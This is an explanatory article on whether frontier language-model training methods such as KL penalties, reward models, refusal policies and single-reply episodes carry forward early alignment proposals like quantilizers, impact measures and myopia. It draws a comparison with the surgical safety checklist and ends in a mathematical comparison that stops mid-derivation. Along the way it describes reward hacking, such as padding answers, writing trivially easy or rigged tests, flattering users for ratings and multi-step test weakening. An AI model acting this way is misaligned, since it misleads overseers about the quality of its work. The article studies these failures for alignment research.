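# Partial and renamed adoption of early AI alignment ideas in frontier model training

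## The early proposals, the modern training pipeline and the claim that they overlap

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Much of its early theory dates from the 2010s, when researchers reasoned mostly about agents that pursue an explicit goal in the world. Today's leading systems are large language models, and the companies that build them rarely mention the older proposals by name. Some writers still argue that these companies use a few of the proposals daily, in a weaker form or under a new label. They count a training penalty that keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself as a kind of "mild optimization", and a network that learns to predict human ratings as a kind of "value learning". They also count the rules under which a chatbot declines requests as a limit on its "impact".

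### The 2016 agenda

The most convenient inventory of the older ideas comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2016 four of its researchers, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed eight topics for research:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: systems that notice when their training data leave a case undecided, and ask a person.
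2. Robust human imitation: systems that reliably copy people who are doing difficult work.
3. Informed oversight: training a system to act in ways that help an overseer judge its performance.
4. Generalizable environmental goals: goals about the state of the world, as opposed to the system's own sensor readings.
5. Conservative concepts: classifiers that leave out odd and borderline examples.
6. Impact measures: penalties that lead a system to reach its goal with few side effects.
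7. Mild optimization: pursuit of a goal without trying too hard.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: systems with no default reason to deceive their operators or compete with them for resources.

The proposals on the list follow two strategies, whose names Taylor and colleagues take from an earlier MIRI paper. "Value specification" means getting the goal right. "Error tolerance" means building a system that stays safe when the goal is somewhat wrong. Their example is a system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators would welcome a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but would object to one that spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Better value specification would give the second plan a bad score, while error tolerance would keep the system away from drastic plans even if they scored well. Taylor and colleagues concede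 that the distinction is blurry, since people also value protection from their own programming mistakes.

Mild optimization belongs to error tolerance: the system should stop once it has achieved its goal reasonably well, and not spend further resources on a slightly higher score. The hope is that a flawed goal does most of its damage at the extremes, which such a system never reaches. (The best-known formal version is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better part of a trusted distribution over actions.)

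Value learning is the proposal that an agent treat human values as unknown, infer them from evidence and act under whatever uncertainty remains. Programmers would not have to write human values down, and the agent would have a reason to ask when the evidence is insufficient. Value learning is not itself one of the eight topics, but Taylor and colleagues assume that a system will have to learn what people want, and the first topic is about making that learning safe.

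An impact measure is a general formula for how much an agent's actions change the world or the agent's own options. Penalizing the agent according to this formula would lead it to avoid large side effects that no programmer had thought to forbid.

Impact measures are easy to confuse with mild optimization. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the agenda, distinguishes them by what they restrict. Mild optimization limits the resources that go into a decision, while an impact measure limits the change that the decision causes. A mild system could therefore still knock down a wall if that were the first adequate plan it found, and a low-impact system could search without limit for the least disruptive plan.

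A chart in the same post matches the eight topics to the headings of two other research programmes, using one symbol for "same concept, different name" and another for rough similarity. It marks impact measures as identical to "domesticity", an older MIRI term, and as roughly similar to "avoiding negative side effects", the phrase that researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere were using that year. So relabelling was already common in 2016 among people in regular contact with one another. Mild optimization has no counterpart in the chart.

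In their agenda, Taylor and colleagues also wanted methods that would keep working on systems far more capable than any that existed. They had in mind guarantees as strong as zero significant mistakes after a certain period. A method that only makes present-day chatbots behave better would fall well short of that, so claims of overlap are usually qualified with the word "weaker".

### From pretraining to a released model

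A frontier pipeline is the sequence of steps by which a leading developer trains and releases a model. It begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which one such network, Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, receives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues the text as if it were a web page, naming George W. Bush and then moving on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

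In reinforcement learning terms, this network is a policy, meaning that it defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over outputs $y$ given a prompt $x$. A plain one-sentence answer to Lambert's prompt already has some probability under the pretrained policy. The later steps mostly redistribute probability among outputs.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects example conversations and trains the network to predict those too, token by token, so that it learns to answer. This imitation doesn't teach the model which of two new answers people would prefer, so the developer asks raters to compare pairs of answers and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model can then score any answer, and this score is the reward.

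During reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert stresses that the reward is at best a stand-in for what people want, and he mentions a bias toward length as one problem developers run into.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the fine-tuned model has three possible responses to the question about 2006. It gives a short correct answer 50% of the time, the same answer padded to four paragraphs 30% of the time, and junk web text 20% of the time. The raters favored longer answers, so the reward model scores the short answer 1.0, the padded one 1.2 and the junk text −1. Training on reward alone, if carried far enough, would produce a policy that pads every answer.

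The usual remedy is to compare the new policy with a reference policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen earlier version of the model. According to the web edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is most often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, though it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

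$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. In the example, the policy that always pads is $\ln(1/0.3)$, or about 1.2 nats, away from the reference.

A KL penalty subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a strength $\beta$, from the reward. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the whole step as reward minus a penalty for drift. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the policy with the best combined score gives the short answer about 53% of the time. The padded answer rises from 30% to 47%, and the debris falls to 0.4%. The penalty limits the damage from the faulty reward by keeping the padded answer from taking over, but it does not correct the reward itself.

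KL divergence is especially sensitive to outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell make this point in the preprint *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024), and regard it as the reason the penalty is a cautious choice. If the reference policy gives an output once in a million times, raising its probability to 10% produces a divergence of about 1.06 nats. Raising another output from 40% to 50%, also an increase of about ten percentage points, produces only 0.02 nats. So if terrible outputs are very rare under the reference policy, a policy that makes them common receives a large penalty.

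Developers have several ways to keep a policy near an earlier one, and the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* describes three successive methods. Trust region policy optimization sets a hard limit on KL divergence. Proximal policy optimization (2017) instead clips the probability ratio, which is how many times more likely an output is under the new policy than under the old one. Direct preference optimization (2023) trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with a KL penalty implicit in the size of its updates. An important difference for the claim about mild optimization is that the "old" policy in proximal policy optimization comes from the latest round of updates, so it changes during training, while a reference policy in the sense used above stays fixed.

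For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, which comes from a check such as running a unit test or comparing the response with a known answer. In the running example, the check might be whether the response names George W. Bush, so the short and padded answers would score the same. Lambert counts this as the newest branch of the work that follows pretraining. He also notes that developers of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, often drop the KL penalty.

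The remaining steps shape the model's conduct more than its skill. Developers write a behaviour specification, a document that sets out how the model should act and whose instructions take priority. They turn parts of it into training data, including examples where the model should decline, such as a request for help with a weapon. They also add filters to the finished model, separate classifiers that check requests and outputs and can block either. The trained habits and the filters together enforce a refusal policy, the rules under which a model declines certain requests, without visibly affecting simple factual questions.

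A model's answers are recognisably different after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lambert gave the same prompt to Tülu 3 405B, which has been through both, and it replied in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009.

### Who says that the old ideas are in there

The boldest claim of overlap appeared in a discussion on an alignment forum. A participant asked which alignment ideas the field had more or less abandoned, and listed several, including impact measures, quantilizers and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal version of value learning. One commenter objected to the inclusion of quantilizers, arguing that a KL penalty against a pretrained model is a more elegant form of quantilization, because both methods start from a distribution believed to be fairly safe and limit how far it is optimized. Developers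 had arrived at this method by accident, adding the penalty because outputs degenerated without it and seldom considering safety.

The same commenter noted that an accidental safeguard is fragile, because developers who never wanted the safety property have no reason to preserve it and may already have dropped it. They can also run many rounds of reinforcement learning, each penalizing divergence only from the previous round's model, so that small changes add up to a large one. The commenter also claimed that developers had accidentally adopted a second idea, "myopia", in which an agent cares only about reward in the near future. Training episodes that end after a single reply have roughly this effect. The commenter was less sure of this claim and allowed that developers might since have moved to longer episodes.

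Better-known researchers' descriptions of the practice lend the claim some support. In the published version of their paper, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) call KL regularization a common countermeasure to undesired behaviour, and write that all current cutting-edge language models are regularized to a purely predictive base policy. The second statement seems too strong, because Lambert remarks that reasoning models often go without the penalty, and a reference policy taken from an earlier round of reinforcement learning is no longer purely predictive. Cohen and colleagues also don't consider the countermeasure dependable, since their main result is that it can fail to control an advanced agent when the base policy is itself a learned prediction of a trusted policy.

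One forum writer took OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning from human feedback as a good sign, because it showed that developers of cutting-edge AI can adopt alignment research. The writer also thought it a bad sign, because it showed that companies were content to apply reinforcement learning to real-world problems to make impressive products. Hardly anyone disputes that labs adopted the technique. The forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* reports that all the labs were using it or its variants to align their models at the time, and adds that it will probably stop working once models surpass their human supervisors. But the method went into products under its own name. Its use shows that developers have adopted value learning only if a reward model is a value learner, which the first writer does not claim.

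The case for counting refusals as impact limitation rests mainly on a resemblance. A chatbot that declines to help with a cyberattack has, in an everyday sense, limited its impact, and so has one that stops before deleting a database. But a researcher who worked on impact measures from 2018 to 2022 judged in October 2024 that the low-impact work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He had devised one of the best-known measures, attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of randomly chosen objectives. It did well in small grid worlds and later in a larger, more chaotic game. He could imagine the formula being used in language-model agents one day, where it might make them check with a person before a drastic step. He could equally imagine that someone simply asks the agent to check and it does, which would serve the purpose of impact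 measures without using the mathematics.

Whether that would count as adoption affects both the credit due to a few theorists and estimates of how long alignment research takes to become useful. Funders and research managers have few ways to make such estimates. One is an adoption record, which lists proposals with the date (if any) at which each entered a frontier pipeline. Such records are hard to compile. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of ongoing research, criticizes the field's lack of common knowledge about which projects were abandoned, why, and which ones continue under another name.

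Small lists make the problem worse. The 2016 agenda has only eight topics, so changing the verdict on one moves the share adopted by 12.5 percentage points. The estimated delay is just as sensitive to a single verdict. If a KL penalty counts as mild optimization, the idea reached commercial language models within about six years of the agenda, but if it doesn't, the idea still hasn't reached them after ten years.

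## What it takes for an old idea to count as adopted

Two people can agree on everything a developer does in training and still disagree about whether it has adopted mild optimization. One may mean that the developer took the method from alignment researchers, the other that the method has the same mathematics. A safety officer who hears "adopted" may assume something else again, namely that the protection promised in the original paper is now in place. These claims need different evidence, and some of them can be true while others are false. It helps to put four separate questions to each proposed match:

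1. Origin: did the practice descend from the idea, through citations, people or documents?
2. Mechanism: does the practice do the same thing as the idea, step by step?
3. Guarantee: do the conditions that made the idea safe hold in the deployed version?
4. Purpose: do developers use the practice for the original reason, and do they keep it when it becomes costly?

Evidence of an idea's origin might be a citation, a design document, or a researcher who worked on the idea and later joined the team that built the system. It can also point to an unexpected source, as when Lambert traces KL control to 2017 work on dialogue agents.

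Comparing the mechanisms of two methods requires a written description of each, detailed enough to compare their steps. A shared aim isn't enough, because different mechanisms can achieve the same aim.

A guarantee is usually a theorem, or at least an argument, with stated assumptions. A quantilizer's guarantee, for instance, assumes that it samples from a trusted distribution, so a copy that samples from an untrustworthy one uses the same mechanism but lacks the guarantee.

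Purpose shows in the reasons developers give for a practice and in what they do when it slows training down.

### Copying, changing and rediscovering

Everett Rogers, the sociologist whose 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations* popularized the study of how new practices spread, came to think that adopters rarely copy an innovation exactly. He called their changes "re-invention" and mostly approved of them, because he thought people adopt an innovation faster and keep using it longer when they can fit it to their circumstances. By this standard, a developer who modifies an old alignment idea may still have adopted it, and requiring an exact copy would exclude nearly every case.

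A practice can spread quickly because its adopters have removed the most demanding part, which may be what made it work. Researchers in implementation science, the study of how health and education programmes enter routine use, have long disagreed about how much adopters should change a programme. Some want fidelity, which *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) defines as the degree to which people implement a programme as intended. Others argue that people won't use a programme unless they can adapt it to local conditions. A common compromise is to protect the essential elements and let adopters change the rest, but this works only if someone knows which elements are essential.

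Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, studied "multiples", his term for similar discoveries that scientists make independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. The discoveries can be years apart. So even a close resemblance between a 2016 proposal and a later training method is weak evidence that the method came from the proposal.

Merton also described the opposite error. Some ideas become so familiar that people stop citing their source and eventually forget it, which he called "obliteration by incorporation". A missing citation therefore doesn't prove independence. He called the habit of reading a new discovery back into vague older texts "adumbrationism". Anyone searching the alignment writing of the 2010s for precursors of current practice will be tempted to do this, and the mechanism question is the best protection against it.

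### The surgical safety checklist

Nobody has run a large study comparing outcomes before and after developers started using an alignment idea. Surgeons have studied a safety practice this way, and the results show that reported use can be high even when the benefit is small.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are simple checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics. Others make the team talk to each other. Everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes what might go wrong.

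In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 from afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Each hospital had a local investigator to lead the project and a full-time data collector, and the central team trained staff by video and visited every site. The hospitals also translated the checklist and adjusted it to their routines, so even the original success included some re-invention.

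In July 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals over two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital introduced the checklist and the other starting three months after. The periods covered 109,341 and 106,370 procedures. The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but the adjusted death rate only went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

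| | Eight-hospital study (2009) | Ontario study (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after, no control group | Before and after, no control group |
| Hospitals | 8, all volunteers with outside support | 101, under a reporting mandate |
| Cases before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths before / after | 1.5% / 0.8% | 0.71% / 0.65% |
| Complications before / after | 11.0% / 7.0% | 3.86% / 3.82% |

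One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams didn't really use the checklist. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and a pioneer of patient safety, took this view in an editorial, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*. He thought that true compliance was far below 98%, because whoever fills in a compulsory form will make sure that every box has a tick. The interviews by Gagliardi and colleagues, whose team included Urbach, support him. They spoke to 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada in 2011, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several had seen colleagues mark it complete when it wasn't. Hospitals had often rewritten it to suit existing habits, and in doing so had removed the moments when the whole team was supposed to talk. (Most of the people invited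 to take part declined or never replied, so the sample may overrepresent those with complaints.)

Leape later put more weight on the lack of support. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he argued that the checklist is meant to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, and that a hierarchical operating room doesn't change in this way just because a ministry wants it to. But he also recommended that hospitals adapt the tool to local conditions, according to a summary of his editorial in PSNet's *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. Adaptation could therefore fix the failure or cause it, depending on what a hospital changes.

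Atul Gawande, whose research group helped develop the checklist, criticised the Ontario study in *When checklists work and when they don't*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist. He objected that three months of data, much of it from operations that almost nobody dies from, could not reveal a realistic benefit. He pointed to a programme in American veterans' hospitals that added a day of team training and cut deaths by 18%. Urbach and colleagues had already argued that a study of more than 200,000 procedures was large enough to detect the big effects found in earlier research. Both points seem right. The confidence interval for their result runs from a reduction of about 20% in the odds of death to an increase of 3%. That excludes anything close to the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009, but is consistent with the 18% reduction Gawande cited.

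The remaining possibility is that the checklist never worked as well as people believed. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a response to their critics, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues complained that hardly anyone had considered this. Hospitals had marked surgical sites and monitored patients' oxygen for years, so it was unclear how a reminder could halve deaths. They also noted that staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, so the patients who get it look healthier. This second argument doesn't clearly apply to Haynes and colleagues, who enrolled consecutive patients whether or not the team completed every item. But at one of their eight hospitals, staff were already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients. That figure didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Either the checklist's conversations caused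 the drop, or something other than the checklist did. Among the four hospitals in rich countries, which resemble Ontario's most closely, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A disappointing result has at least two possible causes. Adopters may not have preserved the idea's mechanism, or the mechanism may never have had the promised effect. We can't tell which from a reported compliance rate of 98%, because it measures neither, or from a statement that a developer "uses" an alignment technique. Someone has to check what the developer does, and then separately whether that would be enough.

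### Five kinds of match

The four answers sort claimed matches into five categories.

| Category | Origin | Mechanism | Guarantee | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same, and kept at a cost |
| Relabelling | Yes, though the name has changed | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Adoption of a component | Yes, for that part | One part only | Only what the part provides alone | Often the same |
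| Dilution | Yes | Yes, but weakened | No | Same at first, but cost often wins |
| Convergence | No | Yes | Needs its own check | Usually different |

Relabelling meets the same criteria as full adoption, so a fair count should treat them alike. The new name matters only because it makes the idea's origin harder to trace. "A KL penalty is just quantilization" sounds like a claim of relabelling, but someone who says this may have evidence only for convergence, where similar methods arise independently.

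A hospital that keeps the surgical checklist's antibiotic check but drops the team briefing has adopted a component. If it instead keeps all 19 items but reads them out while the surgeon is still in the corridor, it has diluted the checklist. The distinction is useful because a component may still provide a smaller guarantee by itself. Giving antibiotics at the right time prevents infections whether or not the team members have introduced themselves. A diluted practice is harder to assess because every part is present, but it may be that none is done well enough to work.

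Convergence requires more than a resemblance between two practices. As a young surgeon, long before the WHO checklist existed, Leape wrote the steps of unusual operations on a small card the night before and memorized them. He had come up with a checklist on his own, but nobody else in the operating room knew about it, so it couldn't do what he later considered most important about checklists. His card therefore fails the mechanism question and belongs in none of the five categories. Many claims about old alignment ideas could fail in the same way, because the old name can fit the new practice in ordinary speech even when the two methods do different things.

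Some cases will be hard to classify. If there is no evidence of where a practice came from, the entry for its origin should be "unknown". A practice can also change from one kind of match to another. For example, a developer might implement a method faithfully for one model, then weaken it for the next because it slows training.

### Which answers matter for which purpose

To credit a research programme with a deployed practice, someone must show that the practice came from the programme and works by the same mechanism. If the mechanism differs, the programme may have inspired the developers, but they deployed something else.

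A funder wants to know whether paying for theoretical work changed what developers do. If engineers found a method without reading the theory, they would probably have found it had nobody written the theory, so for the funder's purpose this convergence counts against the programme. A theorist might reasonably object that being first deserves credit even if nobody noticed the work. Scientists do award priority on that basis, and it seems fair for a prize. The theorists may also have explained why the method works or warned about when it will stop working, but that would be a separate achievement with its own date.

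A safety claim that relies on an old idea requires both the idea's mechanism and its guarantee. Origin is irrelevant, because a theorem applies to any system that meets its conditions, regardless of where its builders got the idea. The mechanism must match because the original proof is about a particular procedure. A practice that works differently might be just as safe, but its defenders would need a new argument. A matching mechanism is not enough, because the proof doesn't cover a system that violates its assumptions.

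Neither use strictly requires the idea to keep its original purpose. A safeguard that developers added by accident still protects people while it is in place. But the developer's purpose is the best guide to how long it will stay, especially because developers revise their training methods with every generation of models. Anyone who relies on an accidental safeguard should find out why the developer wants it and watch for when that need ends.

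### A hard case: single replies as "myopia"

The forum commenter who called KL penalties accidental quantilization also saw accidental myopia in training episodes that end after a single reply. The next turn of the conversation belongs to a new episode, so training doesn't reward the model for acquiring influence to use later.

The most exact statement of what myopia should achieve comes from Google DeepMind, where Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method based on it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximizes

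$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected reward from all later steps up to the end of the episode, $T$, weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Myopic optimization removes the second term.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a model that writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that any valid set of tests earns 1 point and passing code earns another. Thorough tests let the code pass 60% of the time, for an expected total of 1.6. Tests that are correct but trivially easy let it pass every time, for a total of 2. Ordinary training therefore favors easy tests, even though the resulting code may be bad. Myopic training gives the test-writing step 1 point for either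 kind of test, so it doesn't favor the easy ones.

The myopic learner has no reason to prefer thorough tests either, so the method also needs what Farquhar and colleagues call non-myopic approval. An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later and adds that judgment to the immediate reward. If thorough tests earn 0.3 points of approval, the learner will write them. In the actual experiment, ordinary training led the model to write tests that all had the same correct answer. It scored well on its own tests but badly on a hidden set of good ones. The model trained with the new method had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

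In its mechanism, training a chatbot on single replies is identical to myopic optimization. When an episode has only one step, there are no later steps to sum over, so the ordinary and myopic objectives are the same formula. A reply counts as one step however long it is, because Farquhar and colleagues count a new step only when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on. A human rater who guesses which of two replies will be more helpful also provides something close to non-myopic approval.

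Farquhar and colleagues prove a limited guarantee. When their agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence the current state and reward but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence them all. For a chatbot, this means that training doesn't reward it for softening up a user in one reply to get a better rating three replies later. It can still get a better rating by flattering the user now, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge their method can't prevent. The result also doesn't rule out long-term scheming that a model has learned in some other way, since it covers only the incentives that reinforcement learning creates.

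The proof also requires that the approval used as reward not depend on the observed consequences of an action. If a developer scored each reply by whether the user came back the next day, every episode could still be one reply long, but the reward would depend on what happened after the episode ended. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed in experiments that multi-step cheating can return when approval depends on outcomes, even with myopic optimization.

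The case for adoption looks weaker on origin and purpose. The commenter suggests that developers use short episodes because long ones make it hard to work out which action earned the reward, and because the end of a reply is a convenient place to stop. This is plausible, but it is one person's guess, and the commenter also wondered whether developers had tried rewarding models for users' reactions and disliked the results. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend their method for today's systems, because it could stop a model from learning good strategies that people don't understand and because the present dangers are limited. They work at a leading developer and knew their own version of the idea well, so their advice makes it unlikely that their company had chosen short episodes to make its models myopic.

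For a chatbot that only writes text, then, the best verdict is convergence, with a modest guarantee. The case is different for a coding agent that uses tools, which by the definition in *MONA* may take hundreds of steps before it replies, as it runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. The commenter counted such an agent as having a one-reply horizon if it finishes its task and then waits for further instructions. But if the developer rewards it only once, at the end, training credits its early actions for what they made possible later. An agent that weakened a test near the start and passed it near the end would be rewarded for the whole plan, which is the behavior the myopic method removes.

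Some protection survives, because the agent gains nothing from effects that arrive after its task ends. How much survives depends on the length of the task. An episode that covers a week of work leaves far more room for elaborate plans than one that lasts five minutes, and Farquhar and colleagues already described longer training horizons as the trend in January 2025. Standard practice therefore matches myopia less closely as developers turn chatbots into agents, even if every episode still ends with a single reply to the user.

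## Quantilizers and KL penalties compared mathematically

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit movement away from a trusted distribution in different ways, and the difference determines how likely a rare, terrible output can become.

### The quantilizer's bound

MIRI presented the quantilizer in November 2015, in a post about a paper by its researcher Jessica Taylor. She was formalizing satisficing, in which an agent accepts any action that is good enough. An ordinary satisficer can still do something extreme. In the 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to turn all available matter into paper clips, and that plan would meet the requirement. A satisficer could also build a maximizer to do the job.

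A quantilizer chooses at random instead:

1. It starts with a trusted distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over actions, for example how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best ones until they make up a share $q$ of the probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
4. It draws one of these, in proportion to their original probabilities.

The actions it keeps have a total probability of $q$, so it must multiply each by $1/q$ to make them sum to one:

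$$\pi_q(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top share } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left.) The probability ratio $\pi_q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ therefore never exceeds $1/q$. Now let $c(y) \ge 0$ be some harm that the utility function leaves out. Its expected value under the quantilizer is

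$$\sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{q}\,c(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c]$$

A 10% quantilizer causes at most ten times as much expected harm as the trusted distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times as much. These bounds hold even if the designers don't know what the harm is, as long as it is non-negative. If some actions had large hidden benefits, these could cancel out large hidden harms in the average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones.

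Taylor also proved that no other method achieves higher expected utility than a quantilizer while keeping the expected cost within $k/q$ in the worst case. This result assumes the designers know only that the cost is never negative and that its average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at most $k$.

The worst-case cost function for a policy $\pi$ puts all the cost on the action $y$ with the highest probability ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. A cost of $k/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ on that action averages exactly $k$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $k\,\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ under $\pi$. Keeping the worst case within $k/q$ therefore means keeping every ratio within $1/q$. The quantilizer gets the most utility under that cap by multiplying the best action's reference probability by $1/q$, then the next best's, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

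### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty aims for the policy with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into $J$ and collecting terms leaves

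$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only for identical distributions, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The probability ratio at this optimum is $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, which grows exponentially with the reward. In the earlier example with three possible answers about the president in 2006, the padded answer rose from 30% to 47%, a ratio of about 1.6. A 50% quantilizer would keep all of the padded answer's 30% and 20 points of the short answer's 50%, then double both, so it would pad 60% of its answers and never produce junk. In this example, it would follow the faulty reward more closely than the KL penalty does. Its advantage is that the ratio can't exceed 2, however high the reward for padding is.

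For the KL optimum, the ratio has an upper limit only if the reward has one across the outputs that the reference policy can produce. When rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $R_{\max}$, $Z$ is at least 1 and the ratio is at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With a maximum of 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, this is about 22,000. If an output has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a 1 and everything else a 0, the optimal policy produces it 2.2% of the time.

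There is one case in which a KL penalty really does produce a quantilizer. A verifiable reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the reference policy passes with probability $p$, every passing output gets the same ratio,

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, the ratio approaches $1/p$ and the policy becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ restricted to passing outputs, which is a quantilizer with $q = p$. If the reference model passes a programming test in 1% of attempts, and rigs the test to pass in one of every 100,000 attempts, the optimal policy rigs it at most 0.1% of the time. The cap is much weaker on problems that the model almost never solves, because $1/p$ is then very large. Developers of reasoning models, who rely on rewards of this kind, often drop the KL penalty.

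The formula for $\pi^*$ also has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a prior multiplied by a likelihood gives a posterior. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. On this reading, the reward is evidence about which outputs are good, and $\beta$ sets how much that evidence counts. Maximizing $J$ is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so training is then variational inference, a search for the distribution closest to the posterior.

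People who favor this Bayesian reading say that it gives the KL penalty a principled purpose. Without the penalty, the best policy would always produce the single highest-scoring output, while a posterior keeps the variety of the original model. Critics reply that a system meant to act should pick its best action, and that anyone who wants variety can reward it directly. Neither view provides a safety guarantee. If the reward model gives a harmful output a high score, that score is false evidence, and a correct Bayesian update on it makes the harmful output more likely.

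### A harmful output with odds of one in a million

The two methods are easier to compare if each limits the same quantity, the probability ratio $\rho(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. A quantilizer limits its maximum. KL divergence is the average of $\ln\rho$ over the outputs that the new policy produces. Between them lies the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of $\rho$ itself, minus one:

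$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\rho] - 1$$

For a 1% quantilizer, the ratio is 100 for every output it produces, so its chi-squared divergence is 99 and its KL divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. Suppose a developer sets each kind of limit just high enough to permit this quantilizer. If a harmful output has probability $p = 10^{-6}$ under the reference policy, how likely could it become under each limit?

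Call its new probability $x$. The ratio cap gives the answer at once:

$$x \le 100 \times 10^{-6} = 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

For the two divergences, the cheapest way to reach a given $x$ is to shrink the probabilities of all other outputs by the same factor. The chi-squared divergence is then

$$\frac{(x-p)^2}{p(1-p)} \le 99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx \sqrt{99\times 10^{-6}} \approx 0.01 = 1\%$$

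The KL divergence is

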